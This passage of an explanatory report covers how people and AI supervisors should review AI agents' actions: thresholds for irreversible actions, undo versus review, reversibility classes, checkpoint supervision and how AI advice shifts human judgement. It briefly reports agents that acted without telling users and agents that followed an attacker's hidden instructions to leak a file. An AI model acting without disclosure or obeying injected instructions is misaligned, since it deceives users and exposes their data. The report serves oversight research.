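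*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the environmental and financial versions of option value differ. The environmental version, Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value", is what learning is worth to someone who waits. For the scans it is $3,540, the difference between waiting with the audit ($4,140) and waiting without it ($600). The financial version, Dixit and Pindyck's option value, is the net gain from being able to wait, which is $3,140 here. Useful information does not always justify a delay. If a month's delay cost $4,500 instead of $400, the audit would still be worth $450 to a manager who waited, but she would do better to delete the scans at once.

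Option value can also matter less than ordinary mistakes about costs and benefits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

### Different thresholds for approving and holding

Irreversibility also makes the two possible errors unequal. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, B its benefit if it is sound and D the loss if it is harmful. Refusing it gains nothing. Approving it gains (1 − p)B − pD on average, which is positive only if

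p < B/(B + D).

An action with a benefit of $100 and a possible harm of $100,000 is worth taking only if the probability of harm is below about 0.1 percent. If undoing the action caps the loss at $500, that limit rises to about 17 percent.

This calculation assumes that a refusal forfeits the whole $100. Suppose instead that the reviewer can hold the action for a day at a cost of $5, and will know by then whether it is harmful. Approving now rather than tomorrow saves $5 if the action is sound and loses D if it is harmful, so the limit becomes 5/(5 + D). That is 0.005 percent for the irreversible action and about 1 percent for the one that can be undone. Being able to wait and find out makes immediate approval harder to justify in both cases.

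A reviewer therefore needs a high threshold for approving an irreversible action and a low one for holding it. Suppose that 5 percent of proposals are harmful, so that she starts with log odds of 2.94 in favour of approval. When a refusal forfeits the $100, the threshold for approving without an undo is 6.91. If each check favours the right answer by three to one, as with the scans, she needs four more clean results than bad ones before she approves. She needs no further evidence to hold the action, since a 5 percent risk is fifty times the limit. With the undo, the threshold for approving falls to 1.61, so she can approve without running any checks.

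Few people can tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, so it may be easier to reduce D.

### When an undo can replace a review

Suppose that an action is wrong 5 percent of the time, and that a $20 review catches 80 percent of the errors. The expected cost per action, including the review, is:

| | Error costs $100,000 | Undo limits the cost to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $5,000 | $25 |
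| Review | $1,020 | $25 |

A $20 review prevents $4,000 of expected losses when there is no undo, but only $20 when there is one, in which case it only breaks even. If only one of the two is available, the undo is far better, and it leaves the reviewer free to examine something else.

An undo can replace deliberation only if people notice errors reliably and soon. The table's figures apply when someone notices every error while the undo still works. If people notice only 80 percent of errors in time, having an undo but no review costs $1,020 per action, the same as having a review but no undo. Even if they notice 99 percent, adding a $20 review prevents about $60 of losses.

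*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks where incomplete information left a relevant question open. Under one form of the test, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. Under another, three did so 29 to 38 points more often. Under a third, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. Adding an undo option could therefore raise the error rate while users remain unaware that there is anything to undo.

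Many agents cannot reliably undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability. Rollback is even rarer for external effects such as payments and deletions.

Blocking every action that can't be undone can also keep an AI from completing its tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looks for steps to reverse each proposed action, scores how fully they would restore the earlier state, and blocks the action if the score is too low. The check was tested on six AI models in three kinds of simulated customer service. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. The two models that did best on airline and retail tasks without the check did worse on both with it, and one model's retail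 score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure task completion, not how much harm the blocking prevented.

### When waiting does damage or an undo fails

Sunstein points out that either choice in a decision may cause irreversible losses. A government that delays cutting greenhouse gases lets them build up in the atmosphere for centuries, while one that cuts them spends money it cannot recover. Uncertainty about the climate could thus support investing either more or less now, depending on how large and likely the losses are.

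The same problem may arise when the hospital's agent proposes to cut a network connection that is leaking patient records. During a hold, outsiders receive records that nobody can get back. The earlier formula covers this case if B is the loss that prompt action would prevent. If B and D are both $100,000, she should approve whenever the risk of harm is below 50 percent.

People can also undo an action too late to prevent harm. A clerk can correct a wrong dose in a patient's file within an hour, but a nurse may already have given it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives similar examples from software: restoring a local file does not retract a published release, and cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that it has copied. Reversibility should therefore be judged by whether someone can reverse the consequences, which often depends on how quickly they notice the problem.

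Small reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. If an agent deletes one of a hospital's backups each week, the hospital can recover from every deletion except the last by using a remaining backup. A reviewer who judges each step on its own may approve all of them. Kang and colleagues score a whole sequence by its least reversible step, which can miss this kind of harm because no step looks dangerous until the end.

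### Classifying actions by reversibility

A rule that gives irreversible actions more time needs some way to recognise them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can restore a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
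| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act autonomously |

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and then Sufi rated a sample with suggestions from an AI system. The new ratings matched the draft on 75 of 148 tools and were stricter on 67. They show how much a label depends on assumptions, such as who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change first. Because they came from one co-author with AI assistance, they cannot establish which labels are right.

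The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Undoing an action can also do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased any edits a colleague had made in the meantime. A more careful method kept later edits to other paragraphs and left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line.

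Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a private file and opening a web page may each be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call able to send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of agents that had followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The rule would have required approval in all 29 cases where they could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for a rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

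### Checking agents before irreversible actions

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured what an overseer can achieve by checking an agent only before actions marked irreversible. Small AI agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A second AI model, the supervisor, followed a recording of each run. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and final declaration that the task was complete, it saw the run so far and the pending action. Runs averaged 17 of these checkpoints. The supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with its own, but it could intervene only once per run, and the agent then carried on alone.

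The supervisors saw 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure, but did not know which ones. To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before it and let the agent finish five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action. The score was the difference in success rates, minus 5 points for the interruption.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | Interventions in 25 sound runs | Net score over all runs (points) |
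|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors helped substantially, and their unnecessary interventions did almost no harm beyond the interruption. The two best supervisors wrote the most at each checkpoint, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With only five models, this is weak evidence that longer deliberation helped.

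GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at correcting the same failing runs afterwards, when it was given the complete runs and the information that they had failed. Those corrections raised success by 45.2 points. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake later. Because it had only one intervention, using it was itself an irreversible decision, and using it early ruled out stepping in later with more information.

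The study covers AI supervisors and honest mistakes in one simulated business. It does not compare checkpoints at irreversible actions with checkpoints elsewhere, so it does not show that irreversible actions are the best place to intervene. Its list of irreversible actions is also debatable. The list includes stock adjustments, but the tool for making them can add or subtract units, so a second adjustment could correct the count, at least until someone relies on the wrong figure.

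### What a hold can add

A hold keeps an option open but produces no evidence. It can prevent a mistake only if new information arrives, someone takes a second look or an affected person objects, and someone can then stop the action. The expected net gain is the probability that the action is harmful, times the probability that someone discovers this during the hold, times the loss avoided, minus the expected loss from the delay.

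In the earlier example, about 1 percent of actions are still wrong after the $20 review. Suppose that an error costs $100,000 and that each day of a hold brings a 10 percent chance of discovering a still-undiscovered error. The first day then prevents $100 of expected losses, the second $90, and so on. If each day of delay costs $10, the hold should last 22 days. If an error cost ten times as much, the hold should last about 22 days longer, so the best hold, like the best deliberation time, grows with the logarithm of the stakes. If waiting has no chance of revealing the error, the best hold is zero days, however high the stakes.

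Whether people find a mistake during a hold depends on what they do in that time. The hospital's 24-hour hold on deletions could save the scans if the software sends the list to the radiologists and lets any of them cancel. If nobody hears about the deletion until it has happened, the hold only postpones the loss. A day's delay on the $40,000 payment is useful if someone calls the supplier on a known number and asks whether the bank account has changed.

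Holds take little of the manager's review time, because thirty can run at once while she examines proposals one at a time. Where delay does little harm, a hold can therefore be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to catch an error. But if she approves the payment the next day on the same evidence, the hold has only made the supplier wait.

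## How do people adjust their caution to time pressure and stakes?

In theory, the right threshold for a decision follows from the error cost, the delay cost and the evidence rate. The hospital manager doesn't have these figures, so she adjusts her caution by feel, using the clock, the queue and a rough sense of what could go wrong. Psychologists have studied how well people do this without AI advice, mostly in tasks where participants make each judgement in about a second and earn a cent or two for it.

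### Deadlines and instructions to hurry

People settle for less evidence when they have to hurry. Boag and colleagues reviewed simulations of air traffic control and ship surveillance, along with experiments on judging fingerprints and medical images. Every study that increased time pressure found that people lowered their threshold, the amount of evidence they needed before deciding. This held whether researchers shortened the deadline, gave people more items to judge in the same time or told them to put speed first.

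Hurrying may also change more than the threshold. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* lists several such findings. When Voss and colleagues asked people to judge colours, speed instructions also shortened non-decision time. In a memory task, Starns and colleagues found that speed instructions also affected the evidence rate. If hurrying lowers the evidence rate, a rushed reviewer loses accuracy both because she stops sooner and because she learns less each second.

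Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, created five levels of time pressure by varying the penalty for slow answers from block to block. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgements about which way a striped patch was tilted. The patch appeared for 33 milliseconds at one of five contrasts. Rafiei and Rahnev excluded five participants who had not managed to answer fast enough under the strictest penalty. The other 15 answered in 277 milliseconds on average at that level and did barely better than chance. Rafiei and Rahnev fitted the diffusion model separately to each combination of contrast and time pressure, excluding the strictest level. Time pressure affected every part of the model. Between the slowest level and the second fastest, the evidence rate fell by 2.9 standard deviations and the threshold by 2.5.

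Ratcliff and Kang (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained*, offered a simpler account of the same data. They concluded that hurried participants judged the patch normally on some trials and guessed on the rest. Under the strictest penalty, answers given in less than 300 milliseconds were right 52 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. All but one of the participants sometimes pressed a key after 31 milliseconds, too soon to be reacting to the patch. In Ratcliff and Kang's model, participants guessed on 74 percent of trials at the strictest level, 20 percent at the next and none at the other three. When they did judge the patch, their thresholds were about 40 percent lower at the two fastest levels than at the slowest, and their non-decision time was 58 milliseconds shorter.

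This model held the evidence rate constant across the levels of time pressure. Its good fit shows that these data can be explained without a change in the rate, but it doesn't rule one out. Other researchers have added an urgency signal to the model, which pushes the total towards the threshold as time passes, regardless of the evidence. With this signal included, they have found higher evidence rates under a deadline. It is therefore unsettled whether time pressure raises or lowers the evidence rate, though the evidence for guessing is strong.

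Guessing on some decisions is a much worse way to save time than lowering the threshold on all of them. A reviewer with an evidence rate of 1 and a threshold of 2, for example, needs 1.93 seconds on average and errs 1.8 percent of the time. If a deadline forces her average down to 0.76 seconds, she can lower her threshold to 1 and err 12 percent of the time. Or she can examine four decisions in ten as carefully as before and guess on the other six, which takes about the same time but raises her error rate to 31 percent.

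The damage is harder to see in an approval queue. A hurried manager who skips a review will probably approve the proposal without reading it rather than choose at random, and if 95 percent of proposals are sound, she will nearly always be right. The few bad proposals among those she skips will go through. Her average review time would not reveal this, because a few long reviews can hide many skipped ones. Ratcliff and Kang looked at the full distribution of response times, which for some participants had two humps, one for guesses and one for real judgements. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a log of approvals.

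### Do people find the best threshold?

In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested whether people choose the threshold that earns them the most. Participants earned one cent for each correct answer and lost no money for errors. Each block ended after a fixed number of minutes, so they earned most by maximizing their reward rate. In the first experiment, 20 people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. In the second, 60 people judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. The gap between an answer and the next trial lasted half a second, one second or two seconds, and in a fourth condition an extra 1.5 seconds followed each error.

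When the gap is longer, chances to earn a cent come less often, so according to the theory, participants should make better use of each one. They did adjust in that direction, becoming slower and more accurate, but on average their thresholds were too high. In the second experiment, the excess was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of gap and difficulty.

In the second experiment, participants who came closer to the best thresholds tended to earn more (correlation 0.71). Those who earned more than the median differed significantly from the best threshold in only one of the eight combinations. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the best threshold is by definition the one that earns the most. Some high earners may have adjusted their caution skilfully, while others may just have been less cautious people whom the payment scheme happened to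 suit. Some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long over their decisions as other participants.

A few people in the second experiment saved time differently, by holding one key down for a whole block. This answered every trial instantly and was right about half the time. The payment scheme encouraged this, since participants lost nothing for a wrong answer except the cent they would have earned for a right one. The researchers then required participants to release both keys before each trial.

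Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, examined whether excess caution wears off. They paid 17 people two cents per correct answer in a task with moving dots, over 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. At first, participants favoured accuracy at the expense of their earnings. This preference faded greatly with practice, and their performance came close to the best possible when the motion was fairly easy to see.

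Balci and colleagues attribute the remaining excess caution to uncertainty about time. To maximize the reward rate, a person must know how long the gaps are, and people judge short intervals imprecisely. Setting the threshold too low reduces the reward rate more than setting it too high, so someone unsure of the gap is better off being slightly too cautious.

In other experiments, people have come close to the best threshold without so much training. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data from people who combined information from several senses, and found that their reward rates were nearly optimal. Most of these experiments give people a fixed amount of time, whereas the manager has a fixed number of proposals. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*,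 Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) found that people do at least as well with a fixed number of trials.

However, the "too cautious" participants were too cautious only for a game in which errors carried almost no penalty. With practice, they learned to worry less about being wrong, which was appropriate in that game. Reviewers might learn the same thing if they spend months on a queue where clearing the backlog earns praise and mistakes are rarely discovered.

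### Do thresholds fall during a decision?

A reviewer who faces a deadline, or who can't tell how hard a case is, should usually accept weaker evidence as time passes. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) used data from humans and monkeys on three kinds of task to compare models in which the amount of evidence required for a decision stays fixed with models in which it falls over time. Fixed thresholds explained the data better overall, although the result varied with the procedure and may depend on how much practice the participants had.

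When people face a deadline, they seem more likely to lower the amount of evidence they require before choosing. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites work by Thura and colleagues in which people answered with less confidence as a deadline approached. It also reports that the same falling threshold could explain choices made under a deadline in every condition. Murphy and colleagues had found the same in a task with moving dots.

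People who keep a fixed threshold may lose little by it. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019), in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, calculated the rewards from fixed and falling thresholds and found them similar in most of the settings they considered. This would also explain why people often don't learn to lower their thresholds. As *Of monkeys and men* points out, the estimates of excess caution come from models with a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how close people were to the best policy if a falling threshold is allowed.

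If people do accept weaker evidence as a deadline approaches, a countdown on an approval prompt would affect hard cases most. A manager reviewing an AI's proposals would decide the easy ones early. Those still undecided in the last ten seconds would have the least clear evidence, and she would judge them by her lowest standard. That makes sense if the deadline is real, for instance because an offer expires, but if someone chose a two-minute limit only because it seemed reasonable, she would lose accuracy for no benefit.

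### Time spent on the wrong decisions

Balci and colleagues showed participants moving dots at five levels of difficulty, one level per block. The best policy was to use a different threshold for each level. At the hardest level there was no overall motion to detect, so participants would have earned the most by guessing immediately. Instead, they settled on one threshold for all five levels.

A single threshold directs time to the cases where it does least good. The formulas for the diffusion model show this for a reviewer with a threshold of 2 and noise of 1:

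| Evidence rate | Mean decision time (seconds) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 3.70 | 27% |
| 0 | 4.00 | 50% |

She spends twice as long on a case with no information as on a clear one, and still ends up guessing. She may not learn from experience that this is a mistake, because the long reviews are the ones that felt difficult.

In the dots task, using one threshold barely reduced earnings, and it spared participants the effort of judging each block's difficulty and adjusting to it. But every correct answer earned the same two cents. When the stakes differ, a single threshold can lead to much larger losses. In the earlier example of two decisions whose errors cause very different losses, it makes the expected loss six times as large as the best division of the same time would.

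People do not easily learn to treat decisions differently, even when told in advance how they differ. In the canoe task of Khodadadi and colleagues, a cue before each trial showed participants whether it would be easy and valuable or hard and nearly worthless. Several participants never learned to hurry through the hard trials.

A time limit would help when options are nearly equal, such as two equally good glove suppliers, because the choice is hard but matters little. It would do harm with the new bank account, where the evidence may be just as unclear but a mistake is expensive.

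### Rewards and penalties

Raising the stakes does not always make people slower. In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, 39 healthy people had to look at a target and ignore a distractor. When 50 pence was at stake instead of nothing, they started moving their eyes after 271 milliseconds instead of 281, moved them about 5 percent faster, and were distracted less often. A change of threshold could not have improved both speed and accuracy, so the money must have improved the quality of their processing, at least during a brief eye movement. The 10-millisecond gain is small, and the effect may not extend to an hour of reading file lists.

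In experiments reported in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, rewards for success mainly affected the rate at which people accumulated evidence, while penalties for failure mainly affected the threshold of evidence they required before deciding, as the paper's model predicts. This gives some reason to try rewards when reviewers need to concentrate harder and penalties when they need to demand more evidence.

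The form of a penalty can matter as much as its size. In experiments by Bogacz and colleagues, one condition had a two-second delay after every answer, and another had a half-second delay with an extra 1.5 seconds after errors. According to the theory, people should require the same threshold of evidence before answering in both. On average, participants responded at different speeds in the two conditions, although the high earners in the second experiment treated them alike. An organization that replaces a general delay with a penalty for mistakes can't assume that reviewers will respond as the theory predicts.

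High stakes can also speed up a choice without changing how cautious people are. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* describes a model in which each option has its own accumulator and people decide faster when all the options are more valuable. Suppose the first accumulator to reach a threshold of 1 determines the choice. If two attractive options drive their accumulators at 0.8 and 0.7 per second, the choice takes 1.25 seconds. If two poor options drive theirs at 0.4 and 0.3, it takes 2.5 seconds, although the difference between the options is the same. A researcher whose model left this out might wrongly conclude that people had lowered their thresholds for the valuable pair. Similarly, a supervisor could wrongly conclude that a manager who quickly picked one of two excellent bids for a large contract had been less cautious.

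### Air traffic control and ship surveillance

Simulated work comes closer to the manager's situation, because people must divide their attention and the two kinds of error have different consequences. In the air traffic control studies that Boag and colleagues review, participants looked for conflicts, pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. With tighter deadlines, they lowered their thresholds. Time pressure also made them readier to report a conflict than to declare a pair safe, so they raised more false alarms but missed fewer conflicts. That is a sensible trade-off when a miss could mean a collision.

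Time pressure also led people to make more cautious choices in a gambling-like task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, recorded participants' brain activity while they took a series of risks. The researchers concluded that, under time pressure, the brain had sped up its processing without skipping any part of it.

It is less certain that hurried reviewers of AI agents would also lean towards the safer error. Controllers know that a missed conflict is far worse than a false alarm, but people also lean towards whichever answer is usually right. In one experiment with medical images, both novices and experts shifted towards the more common of two diagnoses, though experts shifted less. In an approval queue where 95 percent of proposals are sound, that tendency favours approval, and for a deletion, wrongly approving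 is the dangerous error.

Some of the air traffic participants also had to remember to take a particular action when certain aircraft appeared. This extra duty slowed the rate at which they gathered evidence about conflicts, and they responded by requiring more evidence before reporting on them. That gave them time to notice the special aircraft before answering out of habit. This worked when the deadline was loose, but when it was tight they often ran out of time and gave no answer, which Boag and colleagues consider unacceptable for real controllers. Similarly, drivers in a simulator took in the road more slowly while talking to someone, and they also required more evidence before braking.

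In a ship surveillance task, participants watched five shipping lanes from above, through patches of cloud, and classified passing ships by the equipment on their decks. Palada and colleagues found that people tried harder when deadlines tightened. In a racing accumulator model, the average rate of evidence accumulation rose, but the rates for the right and wrong answers moved closer together.

More effort can bring more errors. Suppose that the right answer's accumulator normally rises by 0.8 per second and the wrong one's by 0.5, but the wrong one has a head start of 0.3. With a threshold of 1, the right answer finishes in 1.25 seconds and the wrong one in 1.4. Under pressure, the rates rise to 1.0 and 0.8 while the threshold stays the same. The right answer now takes 1.0 second, but the wrong one takes only 0.88. In the experiments, people under pressure also lowered their thresholds,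 which makes head starts matter even more.

The extra effort left less for other tasks. In another version of the ship task, participants also had to respond to occasional unrelated signals. When the deadlines for classifying ships tightened, their evidence rate rose for ships and fell for the signals. A manager rushing through approvals may likewise be slower to notice something that no proposal mentions, such as a supplier's message that its email account has been hacked.

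### Using deadlines and penalties to allocate time

People accept less evidence under a deadline, and a uniform deadline has this effect on every decision. If the hospital's software allowed two minutes for each of the thirty proposals, the manager would probably accept less evidence for the bank account as well as for the gloves, and she might start approving some proposals without reading them. Time limits make more sense on the routine proposals alone, where they free time for the others.

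The designer also has to decide what happens when time runs out, since some careful people will not have answered. If an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal, the hospital keeps its scans for another day, which does little harm. But when the proposal is to cut a leaking network connection, the same rule would let patient records keep leaking.

An announced penalty can make people more cautious, but about the wrong decisions. If a supervisor penalizes every wrong approval equally, the manager has as much reason to slow down for a meeting as for the payment, and with only an hour available, any extra time she gives the meeting leaves less for the payment. Penalties that vary with the stakes would be better in principle, but she would still have to keep several thresholds in mind, which Balci's participants did not do even after weeks of practice. She could also avoid the penalty by refusing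 whatever looks unfamiliar without examining it.

There is somewhat better evidence for telling people what matters most. In the air traffic simulations, participants gave more of their capacity to whichever task the researchers told them to put first. Time pressure and the memory task impaired conflict detection less when participants put conflict detection first, and more when they put the memory task first. Marking two of the thirty proposals as important could therefore shift the manager's attention towards those two and away from the other 28.

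These expectations rest on experiments with very small stakes. In those with cash payments, each decision was worth between one cent and 50 pence. The hospital's payment is worth two million times as much as a correct answer in Balci's task. At that level, people might become far more careful, be unable to decide, or give the fortieth such payment about as much care as the gloves. The simulations of air traffic control represent serious consequences, but nobody is hurt when a participant misses a conflict.

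Laboratory participants also get much better opportunities to learn than the manager does. Balci's participants heard a tone after every correct answer and made many hundreds of judgements before their caution came close to the level that paid best. The manager may approve an irreversible deletion only a few times a year, and if nobody needs the scans afterwards, she will never find out whether six minutes was enough.

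## How does AI advice change the way people reach a decision?

When the agent asks the hospital manager to approve a payment, it is in effect recommending approval. Most people in the time-pressure experiments had no recommendation to follow or resist. Psychologists have also fitted evidence-accumulation models to decisions made with an automated aid, to find out which part of the decision process the advice changes.

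### Four routes for advice

The linear ballistic accumulator models a decision as a race between possible answers, each with its own accumulator rising towards a threshold. Advice can speed up the accumulator for the recommended answer (excitation), slow the one for the other answer (inhibition), or move the starting point to give the recommended answer a head start. It can also change the thresholds for both answers, for instance if having a second opinion makes the reviewer less cautious.

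Suppose that without advice, the right answer's accumulator rises by 0.8 per second and the wrong one's by 0.5. Both start at zero and have a threshold of 1. The table shows when each would reach its threshold if advice changed one of these quantities by 0.2.

| Effect of the advice | Advice right: right answer / wrong answer (seconds) | Advice wrong: right answer / wrong answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
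| None | 1.25 / 2.00 | 1.25 / 2.00 |
| Excitation | 1.00 / 2.00 | 1.25 / 1.43 |
| Inhibition | 1.25 / 3.33 | 1.67 / 2.00 |
| Head start | 1.00 / 2.00 | 1.25 / 1.60 |
| Higher thresholds | 1.50 / 2.40 | 1.50 / 2.40 |

The right answer wins every race here, but in the full model, speeds and starting points vary between decisions, so the wrong answer wins more often when the gap is narrow. Excitation, inhibition and a head start therefore all reduce errors when the advice is right and add errors when it is wrong, but they affect response times differently. With excitation or a head start, right advice makes right answers faster. With inhibition, right advice does not change how fast right answers are, but wrong advice slows them down. Higher thresholds slow every answer, whether the advice is right or wrong.

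Excitation can also produce a decision on its own, which inhibition cannot do. If the manager never opened the file, neither accumulator would receive evidence from it, but an excitation of 0.2 would still bring "approve" to the threshold in five seconds.

### Conflict detection with a 90 percent reliable aid

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) measured these effects in a simulation of air traffic control. Twenty-four people watched pairs of aircraft approach an intersection and had eight seconds to judge whether the two would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements over two days, half alone and half with an aid that displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside each aircraft. The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten, and participants knew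 it was imperfect. The researchers compared the aided trials with unaided ones in which the aircraft had the same speeds and distances.

| | With the aid | Matched trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time for right answers when the aid was right | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Time for right answers when the aid was wrong | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

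Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice delayed correct answers by almost half a second, as inhibition predicts. Estimates from the fitted model also supported inhibition. Those for inhibition were 10 to 13 times as large as their uncertainty, while those for excitation were only two to three times as large. Thresholds barely changed. They were slightly lower with the aid in the second session, but simulations suggested that this had little effect on performance. The researchers also tested a model in which the advice gave the recommended answer a head start, and found no support for it.

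Strickland and colleagues suggest that participants relied on inhibition because it let them benefit from the advice without having it determine their decisions. They still accepted wrong advice 27 percent of the time, compared with an error rate of 11 percent on matched trials without the aid. The participants who gained the most accuracy from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79).

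The scoring penalised wrongly accepted advice nine times as heavily as other errors. Participants did not know the exact figure, but the instructions warned them that such errors would be penalised substantially more. In a block of 600 trials, a person who always followed the aid would have scored zero, because 60 wrong acceptances at nine points each cancel 540 right answers.

By a rough calculation from the average accuracies, the aid raised overall accuracy from 89 to about 92 percent, which is also better than the aid's own 90 percent. But a participant with average accuracy would have scored about 373 points per block using the aid, and about 415 if she had ignored it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but the errors it caused lost more points on average.

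The penalty also limits how far the result applies. Strickland and colleagues note that people may use advice differently when accepting a faulty recommendation has minor consequences, and the consequences may seem very minor to a manager whose mistakes rarely come to light. Their aid also failed at random, but an AI agent's mistakes may cluster in the cases that the manager finds hard too. She would then catch fewer of them.

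### When does an aid take over the decision?

The aid in that experiment was about as accurate as the participants. A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), compared aids that were right 75 percent and 95 percent of the time. Participants trusted the 75 percent aid less, and it affected their choices and response times less. They used it mainly as an advisor. With the 95 percent aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice (excitation), and those who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. The first experiment had found no significant link between trust and the effects of advice on accuracy or response times.

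Reviewing both experiments in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) conclude that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better. This change is one of degree, and the experiments do not establish an exact reliability at which it occurs.

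Letting a better judge decide can be reasonable. Someone who is right 89 percent of the time would make fewer errors by always following an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, even though she would accept all of its wrong advice. Whether she should follow it depends on the stakes. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the other evidence, its advice carries the same weight as knowing that 95 percent of proposals are sound. In the earlier example, that was enough to approve a low-stakes proposal unread but not a high-stakes one. By the same calculation, advice from an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would not be enough for either.

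The experiments varied the aid's reliability but not the stakes of each decision, so they don't show whether people still hand over the decision when the stakes are high. A manager who has learned from hundreds of glove orders that the agent is nearly always right may trust it just as much with the bank account. This is a guess based on the model, but it is worrying because most of her experience comes from routine proposals.

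*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied the stakes, but measured answers and confidence, not thresholds. In its second study, AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18 points, and raised confidence by 46 points. Higher stakes did not reliably change the drops in "I don't know" answers and accuracy, and reduced the rise in confidence by only about 10 points. Admitting that she doesn't know would lead the manager to telephone the supplier.

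A queue may also contain proposals from several AI systems of different quality. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments in which people sorted shapes with an aid. Participants processed information more efficiently when the aid's cues were valid than when they were not. The aid improved efficiency more on difficult tasks when each block used a single type of aid, but this was less apparent when the types appeared in random order.

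### Why a higher threshold may not remove the effect of wrong advice

In the sequential test, a reviewer adds the value of the advice to her total once, at the start. Excitation and inhibition instead act for as long as the decision lasts, as if the aid kept repeating its advice. This can be reasonable when cases vary in difficulty, because a long, inconclusive look suggests that her own evidence is weak and the advice deserves more weight. But this continuing influence also means that she can't overcome wrong advice just by requiring more evidence.

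A higher threshold can overcome a head start, as in the earlier race between "refuse" and "approve", but it can't help when advice changes which accumulator is faster. Suppose that "refuse" is right and would rise by 0.8 per second without advice, that "approve" rises by 0.5, and that wrong advice slows "refuse" to 0.45. "Approve" wins in 2.0 seconds with a threshold of 1 and in 4.0 seconds with a threshold of 2. The reviewer would need better evidence or less influence from the advice to change the outcome.

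This follows from the model's arithmetic and isn't an experimental result. Experiments that vary the time allowed test more directly whether extra time helps.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) assumes that advice gives people a head start toward a choice. It proposes that people used to fluent AI output begin close to accepting it, so very little evidence triggers a choice. It recommends building in contradictions to move the starting point back to neutral and make people examine the evidence. If advice mainly changes the evidence rate, as in the air traffic experiments, resetting the starting point would not be enough, though making people look for counterevidence might still help.

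### Using an aid while remembering something else

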